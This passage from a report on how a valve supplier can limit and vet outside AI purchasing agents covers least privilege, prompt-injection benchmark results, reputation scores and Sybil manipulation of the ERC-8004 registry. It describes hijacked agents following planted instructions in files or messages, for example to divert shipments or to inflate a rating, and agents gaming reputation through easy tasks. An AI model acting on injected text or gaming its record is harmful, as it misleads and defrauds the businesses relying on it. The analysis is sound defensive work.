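The supplier's quoting agent is a deputy of this kind, since it takes requests from customers and has its own permission to edit the pricing notes. The purchasing agent can't edit the notes itself, but it can ask the quoting agent to. A language model is probably a worse deputy than the compiler was, because an outsider can argue with it. Tymshare's first remedy would be especially weak here, since a persuasive message could lead the agent to choose the wrong authority.

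So the supplier has to limit its own agents as well. While the quoting agent works on the buyer's request, it could have a ticket for the buyer's quote file but none for the pricing notes. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), however, agents by default have full access to all their tools and data at every step, so an attacker who takes control through one poisoned input can use every tool. The supplier should look especially for permissions that somebody added for convenience, perhaps to let the quoting agent correct typing errors in the notes.

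### Two roles for the same agent

Suppose the supplier already has a partner role that lets trusted customers' agents read the catalogue, request quotes, place orders, change delivery addresses, upload files and write free text to all the supplier's agents. The default role for newcomers lets an agent only read the catalogue and request quotes on a form with fixed fields. The table compares the worst plausible outcome of each action and includes what an honest buyer loses when an action is refused.

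| Action | Worst outcome under the partner role | Worst outcome under the default role |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the catalogue | The agent copies all prices, including special terms, and gives them to a competitor | It copies the public prices, slowly |
| Requesting quotes | It works out the discount formula from thousands of quotes and plants instructions in the comments | It works out the simplest discounts, but has no comment field to misuse |
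| Placing orders | It ties up the whole stock with orders that nobody will pay for | It can't order, so an employee of the buyer has to |
| Changing addresses | It sends a paid shipment to a thief | It can't correct a wrong address before the lorry leaves |
| Uploading files | A drawing with hidden instructions hijacks every agent that opens it | An honest buyer can't send the drawing for a special part |
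| Writing to all internal agents | A false discount gets into the shared notes and reaches other customers | An honest buyer can't ask whether the valve tolerates seawater |

The partner role also allows harmful combinations of permissions. A hijacked agent that can both place orders and change delivery addresses can order €50,000 of valves on the buyer's account and have them delivered to a warehouse that the attacker rents. If it could only place orders, the valves would go to the buyer, and if it could only change addresses, it would have to wait for a shipment to divert. The supplier could keep both permissions in the role but require a phone call before an agent uses both in the same week.

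The drawback of the default role is that a purchasing agent can't buy anything with it. The supplier can reduce this problem by granting the narrow, single-use permission described above. After the agent requests a quote and a person at the buyer accepts it, the supplier lets the agent place that one order.

### Attack success and task completion in tests

Without such limits, the system depends on the model to resist attacks. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 attacks each in two set-ups. On average, carefully crafted attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agents worked step by step and 79.05% when they made a plan first. More capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they are better at following complex instructions.

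Other tests have found much lower success rates. Muruaga cites a competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which the rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The rate evidently depends a lot on the model and the attack. But all 13 models were vulnerable to some attacks, and even at 0.5%, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages can expect five successes.

Several teams have measured how far privilege control reduces attack success. Most used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, office and Slack tasks while their tools return results containing planted text meant to redirect them. Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent are similar benchmarks. *NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policies into rules that software applies to each tool call.

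| Source | Test | Attack success without control | With control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| *NOMOS* | AgentDojo banking tasks, two models | 46.5% and 44.1% | 0% for both |
| Muruaga | AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| Muruaga | AgentDojo, deleting data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Muruaga | AgentDojo, altering bookings, calendars or payments | 90.5% | 12.1% |
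| Muruaga | InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The rows are not directly comparable. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the attack first had to fool the model. On AgentDojo, Muruaga skipped that step and inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, as though the attacker already controlled the model. This test is harsher and probably more useful for a supplier that knows nothing about the models its customers use.

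Shi and colleagues' figures are also conservative in one respect, because they assumed a careless user who approves every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the rules and each request, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero.

The effect on ordinary work is less clear. Shi and colleagues found that agents completed about as many tasks with the controls as without them. In Muruaga's tests, completion fell from roughly 84% of tasks to 76% (8.6 percentage points) when a simulated human could approve blocked actions, and to 70% (13.9 points) when the software refused them outright. With human approval, completion fell by ten points on banking tasks and not at all on travel tasks.

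A much simpler control also did well. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the task and picks the tools the agent will need, and the software removes the rest. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated this control's results from AgentDojo's published records. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and agents completed 69.7% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 67.1% with no defence. A classifier that tries to recognise injected text let about as many attacks succeed (7.9%) but cut completion to 42.1%. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing whole tools reduced completion, because it blocks a tool even when the agent needs it for one harmless call. The recalculation covered only 76 tasks, so its margin of error of about ten points each way is too wide to settle whether removing tools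 reduces completion.

In all these experiments, the defenses protected a user from that user's own agent after it had read hostile text. The supplier's quoting agent is in this position whenever it reads a customer's message, so the results apply to it fairly directly. They apply less well to the purchasing agent, because the supplier doesn't know what task the buyer gave it and so can't derive rules from that task. A fixed default role avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the task. Nobody seems to have tested such a role on agents from another company, and Muruaga presents no data from systems in production.

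### Harm within the permissions

The 60.4% in the last row of the table comes from attacks that need only one permitted action. If an agent may pay bills, a rule about action types can't distinguish a correct payment from a wrong one. The rules in *NOMOS* are finer, but they still let some harm through. In the banking tasks, planted text diverted payments to recipients the user already paid, which the rules allowed. In other tasks, an agent deleted things on an attacker's orders, and one emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, which the written policy did not forbid.

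The supplier's default role has such gaps as well. Suppose the supplier gives a discount on orders above a secret threshold between 1 and 1,000 valves. A purchasing agent can ask for a quote for 500 valves and see whether the price per valve drops, then try 250 if it does or 750 if it doesn't. Each quote halves the remaining range, and $2^{10} = 1024$, so ten quotes are enough to find the threshold. A limit of 20 quotes a day would stop an agent from copying a complicated price list but would not protect this threshold.

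Banning combinations of actions prevents some harm that single permissions miss, but only if somebody thinks of the combination. With a complete list, Muruaga's software blocked all 544 attempted data thefts in InjecAgent. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded. The software also keeps no record of earlier actions after a session ends, so an agent can read confidential data in one session and send it out in the next. An outside agent can reconnect at any time, so the supplier would have to track actions across sessions and across all of the same buyer's agents. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems in authorisation for agents.

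Another gap is that a permitted message can contain false information. If the supplier lets a regular customer's agent write free text, the false discount passes the check because the sender, recipient and action are all permitted. Shi and colleagues exclude from their system's scope attacks that change only what an agent writes, without a dangerous tool call. The supplier therefore also has to limit the agent that receives and answers free-text questions, so that it cannot change prices or write anything that the billing agent reads.

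Least privilege reduces the harm an outside agent can do, but it still leaves a good deal of bad behaviour possible, and the supplier needs other evidence to tell a difficult customer from a dishonest one. The supplier loses some bargaining power if ten quotes reveal a discount, but it could lose a lorry-load of valves if it gave the agent the partner role.

### Needs that nobody can list in advance

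Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the job requires, which is often doubtful for an agent. *Clawed and Dangerous* makes this objection to conventional security in general. Engineers used to define a program's acceptable behaviour before release, but an agent's behaviour is determined while it runs, by the user's vague request and whatever the agent reads. A buyer who wants valves for a desalination plant may not know at the start that the agent will have to ask about alloys and send a drawing.

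The supplier is in a better position than the maker of a general assistant, because it sells valves and knows what its customers usually do. Its ordering system offers perhaps a few dozen actions. Although the supplier can't predict which of them a particular agent will need, it can decide beforehand how dangerous each one is.

For the rest, the supplier can let agents request more permissions during a task, as in Shi and colleagues' design, but someone then has to answer the requests. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 outside agents visit each month and each visit leads to ten rule changes. If 6% of the changes add permissions, as on AgentDojo, the supplier gets 600 requests a month, which take 20 hours to answer at two minutes each. If 2% of the requests are hostile, a clerk has to spot 12 bad ones among 588 good ones.

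*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* cites research on warning fatigue, in which people who see too many security warnings start to approve them without reading. The supplier should therefore ask its clerk to decide only a few requests. Software could automatically grant harmless requests, such as access to a technical data sheet, and refuse address changes unless the buyer phones. The clerk would see only the cases in between.

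*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gives a reason not to avoid these requests by granting spare permissions at the start. It examines agents that choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. It proposes instructions and training that make an agent prefer the weaker tool and retry after a temporary failure before trying the more powerful one. The supplier can't train the buyer's agent or be sure that it will follow the supplier's instructions, so the safest course is to leave the powerful tool out of the default permissions.

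### When a refusal leaves the customer stuck

Saltzer and Schroeder regarded a wrongful refusal as the safe kind of mistake. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman describe a case in which a refusal harms the user. A user asks an agent to secure a rental flat. The agent pays a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, far more than the user agreed to share. A security monitor notices this and correctly stops the process. The user loses the deposit and gets an error message. A person in the same position could have argued with the agency or chosen to hand over the data rather than lose the money.

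This can happen at the supplier without any attack. Suppose the purchasing agent pays a €2,000 deposit to reserve valves with a special seal. The supplier needs a drawing before it can make the seal, but the agent's role doesn't allow uploads. The ordering system follows its rules as written and refuses the file, so the reservation lapses and a good customer loses the deposit.

Bhatia and Neuman propose that any permission to incur a cost should also include the remedy. Whoever grants the agent permission to pay the deposit would also record that the supplier must refund it if the process stops. They adapt this from sagas, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a long process with an action that compensates for it. Some agent systems already use sagas, but they keep the compensating actions in the agent's plan. Another company's agent never sees that plan, so the remedy has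 to be in the permission.

Under the proposal, a system facing an irreversible loss would show the user the choice before it stops. But the user may be asleep when the question arrives, and frequent questions bring back warning fatigue. It is also unsettled which company would be legally responsible for carrying out the remedy. The proposal comes from a position paper, and nobody has tested it on real transactions.

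Bhatia and Neuman also raise an objection to their own idea. If recovery is cheap, developers may become careless about preventing mistakes, because somebody else pays for the clean-up. They present this as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in systems of this kind. In the valve example, the incentive might even be the opposite. The supplier writes the restrictions and would also pay the refunds, so it has a reason to fix a role that blocks honest customers.

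If every refusal triggers a refund, though, a hostile agent can reserve the supplier's whole stock, deliberately request something forbidden and get its deposits back. The supplier would have to limit refunds to cases where its own process required the refused step. It would be simpler to check, before taking any money, whether the agent has all the permissions the order will need. The supplier could also publish the default role's permissions, so that a buyer knows in advance when a person will have to take over.

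How strict the role should be depends on what the refusals cost compared with the harm they prevent. In the earlier invented example, the credential check admitted 18 adversarial agents and about 970 others. Suppose each adversarial agent could take €50,000 under the partner role but only €500 under the default role. The default role then saves up to

$$18 \times (50{,}000 - 500) = 891{,}000$$

euros, or about €920 for each honest agent. It pays for itself as long as its refusals cost less than that per honest agent. But if a typical adversarial agent would take only €1,000 under the partner role, the saving falls to €9,000, or about €9 per honest agent, and a few lost sales could outweigh it. The supplier can make the same comparison for each action separately. It will probably favour refusing address changes, where one success is expensive, and allowing questions about seawater, provided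 they go to an agent that can't change anything.

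## Reputation as evidence about an unknown agent

How strict the supplier's default role should be depends partly on how many visiting agents would abuse a wider one. A valid credential gives the supplier little information about that, but a reputation, a record of an agent's past conduct that others can consult, may give it more. The record could show whether the buyer paid for what its purchasing agent ordered, how often the agent let reservations lapse, and whether it followed the rules of other systems that admitted it.

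In the earlier invented example, 18 adversarial agents and about 970 others passed the credential check, so 1.8% of the admitted agents were adversarial. Suppose other companies have already reported half of the 18 for misbehavior, and have wrongly reported 1% of the harmless agents. If the supplier turns away every agent with a report against it, 9 adversarial agents remain among about 969, or 0.9%. That is a much bigger reduction than the credential check achieved, but it comes entirely from excluding agents that were caught misbehaving earlier, so an adversarial agent that has behaved honestly so far gets through as easily as a harmless one.

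Two suppliers may also respond differently to the same record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal for how agents should hand work to each other, uses "reputation" for an agent's public, verifiable history and "trust" for the private threshold that each party sets for a particular task. A supplier may accept a record for an order of standard valves but not for a custom-made pump.

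### From reports to a score

A reputation system starts by collecting reports. After a deal, the supplier might report that the buyer paid on time, or a haulier that the purchasing agent cancelled three bookings late. Anyone who reads these reports later needs to know that the deals took place, so Tomašev and colleagues propose signed receipts. The party that set a task checks the result, then signs a statement that a particular agent completed the task on a certain date and to a certain specification.

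*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, a commercial system in which both sides sign the record of each interaction. This stops one side from inventing an interaction, though two accomplices can still invent one together. A registry run by a single company then calculates the trust score.

The system also has to decide how much each report counts. A report from a long-standing customer should probably count for more than one from an account that somebody opened yesterday. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for networks where strangers exchange files, bases a reporter's weight on the reporter's own reputation. Each member divides one unit of trust among the members it has dealt with, giving more to those with which it has had better experiences. If member $i$ gives member $j$ the share $c_{ij}$, the score of member $j$ is

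$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j.$$

Here $p_j$ is a baseline score for a few members trusted in advance, and $a$ is its weight. Because each score depends on the others, the software starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

This makes fake members much less useful. Suppose a fraudster's fakes give all their trust to one another and $a$ is 15%. If no honest member trusts any of them, their scores settle at zero, whether there are ten fakes or ten thousand. If honest members pass 1% of the network's total trust to the ring in each round, the ring ends up with

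$$0.01 \times \frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 5.7\%$$

of the total. Adding more fakes only divides this amount further, so the fraudster has to fool real members. But the ring does hold more trust than those members gave it, because it keeps passing the trust around inside. The network also has to agree on whom to trust in advance, which is the same difficulty the supplier had with unknown issuers.

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) uses a similar calculation but separates reputation by topic, so an agent's good record in medicine does little for its standing in law. The method identifies the topic from the content of each interaction. In the experiments, interactions with private content got only 0.3 times the normal weight. Much of the valve trade would be private in this sense, since companies rarely publish their correspondence. Seliuchenko reports that fake identities, vote rings and similar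 attacks reduced the precision of the rankings by at most four percentage points. That result comes from a vendor's own test with 50 agents, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform in a large market with determined fraudsters.

A simpler score ignores who made each report and counts outcomes. For an agent with $r$ good and $s$ bad outcomes, the beta score is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

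This is the estimated probability that the next deal goes well, for an observer who started out considering every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent with no record gets 0.5, one good deal raises this to 0.67, and eight raise it to 0.9. A system can weight the reports that go into this estimate, for example by counting a doubtful one as half an outcome.

Finally, the supplier might use the score to refuse agents below a certain value, or to have a clerk review their orders. It should also look at the number of deals behind the score, because an agent with 200 good and 100 bad outcomes has the same score of 0.67 as the new agent with one good deal.

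### Many small deals and one large fraud

After 98 small honest deals, the purchasing agent has a beta score of 99/100, or 0.99. It then commits one large fraud, and its score falls only to 99/101, or 0.98. If the supplier accepts every agent above 0.95, this agent would still be accepted after four frauds and would fall below the limit only after the fifth.

One repair is to weight outcomes by value. Suppose each honest deal was worth €100 and the fraud €40,000. Counting euros instead of deals gives

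$$\frac{9{,}800+1}{9{,}800+40{,}000+2} \approx 0.20,$$

which would warn the next supplier. It would not have helped the victim, because the score was almost exactly 1 until the fraud happened.

The beta score treats all deals alike, but a fraudster can choose which one to cheat on. The fraudster gives up little by behaving honestly in small deals, and doing so builds the record needed for a large one. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related trick, in which an agent improves its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The supplier should therefore compare a new order with the largest similar orders in the agent's record. Ninety-eight orders of €100 are decent evidence about the next €100 order but poor evidence about a €40,000 order, which is a reason to cap the amount at risk whatever the score.

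Even an accurate reputation score of 0.99 shows only that prompt injections have rarely succeeded against the agent so far, not how it will react to a new one.

### When a good name deters

Reputation can also prevent harm by giving the agent's principal something to lose. Suppose access to the supplier is worth 20 to the buyer in each period, perhaps in thousands of euros. The buyer has a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that it values income one period away at 95% of income today. Its future income from this access is then worth

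$$20\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots) = \frac{20 \times 0.95}{1-0.95} = 380.$$

If the buyer would lose access forever after a fraud, a fraud that brings in 300 doesn't pay.

But the buyer may be able to drop the purchasing agent's identity and return with a new one. This is called whitewashing. If it can come back after ten periods without earnings and then earn as much as before, it loses only

$$20\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{10}) = 380\,(1-0.95^{10}) \approx 152.$$

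The same fraud now leaves a profit of almost 150. Even without whitewashing, an impatient principal has little to lose, because the future income is worth only 80 at a discount factor of 0.8.

The supplier could respond by making newcomers wait longer. The wait would have to be 31 periods to deter a fraud worth 300. But the supplier can't tell a returning fraudster from an honest newcomer, so honest newcomers would have to wait just as long, and most would probably buy their valves elsewhere.

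*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models many players who meet at random, occasionally make mistakes and can change their names for free. Cooperation is still possible if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation, so free name changes leave every honest newcomer worse off. One way to avoid this is to give each participant a single pseudonym that it cannot replace, which ties it to its record without revealing its real name.

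The calculation above assumes that a fraud brings in the same amount whatever the agent's reputation. But a supplier may let a well-regarded buyer's agent reserve more stock or order more on credit, so a fraud can take more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this with an agent that sells a service. A better score and a longer record bring the agent more business. In each period it can behave honestly and keep a fee $f$ on that business, or take a larger share $\theta$ of it and start again with a poor record.

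If reputations change very slowly and there are no deposits, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the value of collecting the honest fee forever. In most of their numerical examples, the fee is 6% and a cheat can take 70%. With $\beta = 0.95$ the right-hand side is 1.2, so a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. With $\beta = 0.9$ it is only 0.6, and a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. The condition gives only the direction of this effect, and honesty may still be the better choice for a particular agent.

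The two calculations are fairly consistent. At a fee of 6%, an agent that earns 20 a period handles about 333 of business. If it cheats, it takes 70% of this, or 233, which is 213 more than it would have earned honestly in that period. That gain is less than the 380 it would lose through permanent exclusion but more than the 152 it would lose by waiting ten periods. In the full model, restarting has its own cost and the agent rebuilds its business gradually, so the loss depends on how quickly others start to trust the new name.

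Gatta and colleagues also compare agents that must start over under a new identity with agents that can keep their old one at a lower score. Cheating is generally worthwhile in more situations when the agent can keep its old identity, because part of its good record survives. Under the beta score, the penalty can be very small, and an agent that drops from 0.99 to 0.98 doesn't need a new identity. To deter large frauds, a registry should therefore erase an agent's good record after a confirmed fraud instead of averaging the fraud into its score.

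In the model, the optimal effort for an agent that stays honest falls as its score rises, because an agent near the top gains little from further improvement. Optimal effort increases with the length of the agent's record, because a longer record makes each improvement in the score more valuable.

These results are theoretical, and Gatta and colleagues have not tested them on real agents. They assume that whoever chooses to cheat loses reputation, which isn't true of a criminal who hijacks the purchasing agent.

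### Fake, malicious and overly kind reports

So far, the reports have been accurate, but a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent agents, can make them worthless. Instead of completing 98 honest deals, the fraudster can set up 98 fake suppliers that each report one. People have long done this with fake reviews, but software can now create the identities, carry out plausible conversations between them and write the reports with little human work.

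The same method can damage a competitor. Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation sabotage, in which somebody assigns an agent a genuine task and then falsely reports that it failed. New agents are the easiest to harm. Two false reports reduce the beta score of an agent with eight good deals from 0.9 to 0.75, but they lower the score of an agent with 98 good deals only from 0.99 to 0.97. Requiring signed proof of a deal helps against people who never dealt with the agent, but a saboteur can get that proof by placing a small real order.

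An accurate report can still lead people to blame the wrong party. If the buyer instructs its agent to do something malicious, the agent's record may suffer because it faithfully carried out the instruction. Tomašev and colleagues want audits to separate failures by the agent from malicious instructions. The supplier has to stop the orders either way, but the distinction matters later, when it decides whether to accept the same agent software from another buyer.

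Reports may also be too positive. People often leave generous reviews. In an early study of eBay, Resnick and Zeckhauser found that about 99% of buyers' comments were positive. Language models may have a similar bias, because they tend to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that AI assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it. An agent reporting on a business partner is in a different situation and may be more critical, but the supplier shouldn't count on that.

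Suppose a reliable agent causes problems in 2% of its deals and an unreliable one in 20%. If the agents that write the reports mention only one problem in ten, the records will show problems in 0.2% and 2% of deals. Both agents will look reliable, and the supplier will need ten times as many reports to see the same number of problems.

The rated agent may even influence the report. The quoting agent reads all of the purchasing agent's messages before writing its report, and one of them might contain a hidden instruction to give full marks. Ordinary software can record facts such as the date of payment or the number of lapsed reservations without this risk, but it can't judge whether the agent tried to mislead anyone. The supplier therefore still needs some written reports, preferably from a person in the more serious cases.

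### The experience with ERC-8004

A public experiment began in January 2026 with ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so old entries are very hard to change secretly. Anyone may register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator may rate it. The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but this part was not yet in use on the blockchains in the study below.

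Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the registrations and ratings on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
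| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents seem to be placeholders. A more serious problem is that hardly any ratings include evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. The standard has an optional field for proof of payment, but the system doesn't check it. Reviewers might have made real purchases without mentioning them, so Xiong and colleagues also examined payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had sent any payment of the usual type during the study period.

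To find likely Sybils, the researchers checked which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers who shared a source. A shared source suggests Sybils but doesn't prove it, because a platform that gives its users their first coins would create the same pattern. But in the largest groups, reviewers went through many agents in turn and gave them similar scores with the same labels, which looks much more like a program than like independent customers.

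Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had only flagged ratings, so no comparison was possible for them.

Manipulation was also very cheap. Suppose an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, and its owner wants to raise the average to $\tau$ on a scale that ends at 100. The number of perfect ratings needed is

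$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau-m}{100-\tau} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With five ratings that average 88, a single perfect one brings the agent to 90. With 100 ratings that average 80, it takes another 100, which would cost about 27 cents on Base. The median agent in the study needed just one rating to reach 90. The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open a new account and use that.

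The software accepts almost any number as a rating, including numbers outside the range of 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Many ratings also aren't comparable, because some use a scale from 0 to 5 and others a scale from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, and some entries are revenues in dollars.

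The ERC-8004 specification warns that an average over all reviewers is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Its design relies on users to choose which reviewers to believe and on other services to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that this layer of reviewer ratings doesn't exist yet. A supplier that consults the registry today would have to build its own filter.

Their recommendations include using the median instead of the average, requiring evidence of a real interaction, and limiting the influence of each funding source instead of each account. The median would keep a single extreme rating from distorting the score. It alone would do little against the pattern on Base, where flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings, because whoever controls more than half of an agent's ratings also controls the median. The funding-source limits and the evidence requirement are therefore probably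 more important, but they would also be harder to introduce because honest reviewers would have to do more work.

Another weakness is that an ERC-8004 identity is a token its owner can transfer to someone else. Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so a fraudster could presumably buy an agent with a good record instead of building up a record.

The study doesn't show that the manipulation cost anybody money. The amounts were small, as the median agent with attributable payments on Base had received only about $0.70. Much of the activity may have been an attempt to make new projects look popular. The ERC-8004 figures are a warning about systems where opening an account and filing a report cost almost nothing. A closed registry for industrial buyers that requires a paid invoice for every report would be much harder to fill with fake ratings.

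### Taking a record to another organisation

Even an honest record may mislead in a new place. Suppose the purchasing agent used to book lorries with a haulier that allows free cancellation up to an hour before departure. The agent booked three lorries for every load and cancelled two in time. The haulier correctly gave it a perfect score, because the score measured only whether the agent followed the haulier's rules, and it broke none. If the agent orders valves the same way, it will tie up the supplier's stock, and the supplier will have to turn other customers away.

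Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of agents registered on more than one blockchain and found no significant correlation between their scores on different chains. This fits the idea that reputations don't carry over well, but it is weak evidence that the agents behaved differently on each chain. Many of the ratings are doubtful and the scales vary, so the scores might be unrelated even if the agents behaved the same everywhere.

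A supplier that receives only a number can't tell what it is based on. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* examines this problem for a different kind of score, which estimates how well an agent's action matches what its user wanted. When such a score crosses a company boundary, the recipient can believe it blindly, try to repeat the assessment without the original information, or ask for the evidence, which may include private conversations. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a bare score is worse than no score if the recipient believes it blindly. A recipient with no score knows that it has to make its own judgement, but engineers may treat a number as if somebody had checked it. They conclude that a system should refuse to act on an outside score that it can't assess.

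They go further and conjecture that it may be impossible in principle to transfer this kind of trust without the underlying data. The argument seems weaker for reputation than for their original case, where nobody can look into a user's mind afterwards to confirm what she wanted. The supplier could often check the important facts about a buyer without reading any conversations. For example, a bank statement can confirm that the buyer paid an invoice.

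This is the attraction of signed, context-specific attestations, which Tomašev and colleagues prefer to a single score. An agent would carry a portfolio of statements from the parties it has dealt with, each about a particular skill or kind of work. The haulier might sign a statement that the purchasing agent made 120 bookings between January and June, cancelled 80 of them within the permitted time and paid for the other 40 without a dispute. The supplier would immediately notice the 80 cancellations, which the perfect score did not show.

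Companies already do something similar when they ask a new customer for trade references. An attestation is easier to check, because software can verify the signature and compare the figures with the supplier's own rules. It also reveals much less than a conversation log, though the supplier can still learn which haulier the buyer uses and how much it ships.

Signed attestations have weaknesses too:

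- An agent can leave out the bad ones. If the purchasing agent has dealt with ten companies and shows statements from the three that liked it, every statement may be true and the overall picture still false. A complete log of the agent's deals would prevent this, but it would also expose the buyer's other business.
- The signer may be an accomplice, or one of the fraudster's own companies, so the supplier has to assess it just as it would an unknown issuer.
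- A good reference costs the signer time and may create liability, while most of the benefit goes to others. Many companies might sign only bland statements, or none at all.

The supplier can reduce these problems by asking for particular statements instead of accepting whatever the agent offers. It might require payment records from a bank or credit insurer it already knows, and a reference from at least one other seller with similar rules on reservations. A buyer with a short history often won't be able to provide these, so the supplier would have to start with small orders and collect its own evidence.

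The supplier should also keep records about the buyer separate from records about the agent. If the buyer replaces its purchasing agent, the buyer's payment history remains useful, but the old agent's record on reservations and messages is a much weaker guide to the new agent. The supplier could then still offer the buyer its usual payment terms while watching the new agent as closely as it would a newcomer.

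## Graduated trust and its withdrawal

A supplier that starts an unknown agent on small orders needs rules for when to allow larger ones and when to stop. Under graduated trust, an agent's permissions and limits widen with a good record and shrink after a bad one. Tomašev and colleagues call this "graduated authority" and propose that low-trust agents face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention.

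### Trial orders

People traded this way long before AI agents existed. In a 1992 survey, Egan and Mody found that American companies buying from developing countries often began with a small order, perhaps for a simple product. Rauch and Watson modeled this practice in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (1999).

Here is a simplified version. A large project costs the buyer 100 and returns 300 if the foreign partner is competent, or nothing if it isn't. The buyer puts the chance of competence at 30%. Investing at once would lose money on average, since 0.3 × 300 − 100 = −10. A trial order costs 5, takes one period and reveals whether the partner is competent. The buyer then invests only in a competent partner and can expect

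$$0.95 \times 0.3 \times (300-100) - 5 = 52,$$

where 0.95 is the discount factor for the delay. Rauch and Watson show that a trial is most attractive for partners with middling prospects, because a buyer should invest in a very promising one immediately and drop a hopeless one. Buyers are also more likely to start small when other partners are expensive to find. And a trial teaches them more if it resembles the large order.

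In this model, the partner either can do the work or can't. A cheat is harder to test because he can choose to pass a test. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies two partners who are each unsure about the other. They set the stakes together and decide separately, over time, whether to cooperate or betray. In the equilibrium the paper examines, the stakes start small and change as the partners learn about each other. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, this can expose cheats, because a party that would gain nothing from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while the stakes are still low.

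*Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) models a relationship in which one party sets the size of the project each period and the other decides whether to cooperate or betray. Only the second party knows how much it would gain from betrayal. The supplier is in a similar position to the first party when it sets an order limit for the purchasing agent.

### Three levels for the purchasing agent

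Suppose the supplier adds three order limits to its default role for newcomers. An order is clean if the buyer has paid for it, there was no dispute or breach of the rules, and the complaint period has ended.

| Level | Limit on unpaid orders | Requirement | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | €100 | Valid credential | A clerk releases every order |
| Second | €1,000 | 30 clean orders | A clerk checks a sample |
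| Third | €10,000 | 300 clean orders | Audit afterwards |

The limit has to cover all unpaid orders together, or an agent at the entry level could place fifty orders of €100 at once. It should also apply to all of a buyer's agents combined.

A late payment might move the agent down one level, and a broken rule might move it back to the entry level. Signs of a hijacking or a stolen key should lead to suspension until the buyer has fixed the problem. Confirmed fraud by the buyer should exclude the buyer and all its agents.

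The supplier should publish the rules for promotion so that honest buyers can plan, but not the exact alarm thresholds. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger conditions for automatic brakes on shared resources so that agents can't game them.

Several recent designs use similar levels for a company's own agents. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person, but demotion is automatic when quality drops. This asymmetry makes sense for the supplier too, because it can lose a shipment by wrongly promoting an agent, while wrongly demoting one usually just causes a delay. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), an architecture for running computer networks, also demotes agents automatically, but only for the category of incident in which they fail too often. Repeated human overrides of an agent's decisions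 also prompt a review.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns trust levels to skills instead of agents. A sales agent may assess potential customers on its own but only draft contract terms for a person to handle. Legal commitments and large refunds need approval whatever the agent's trust levels for other skills, and no language-model agent can edit the trust settings. The design does not specify how results should move a skill from one level to another.

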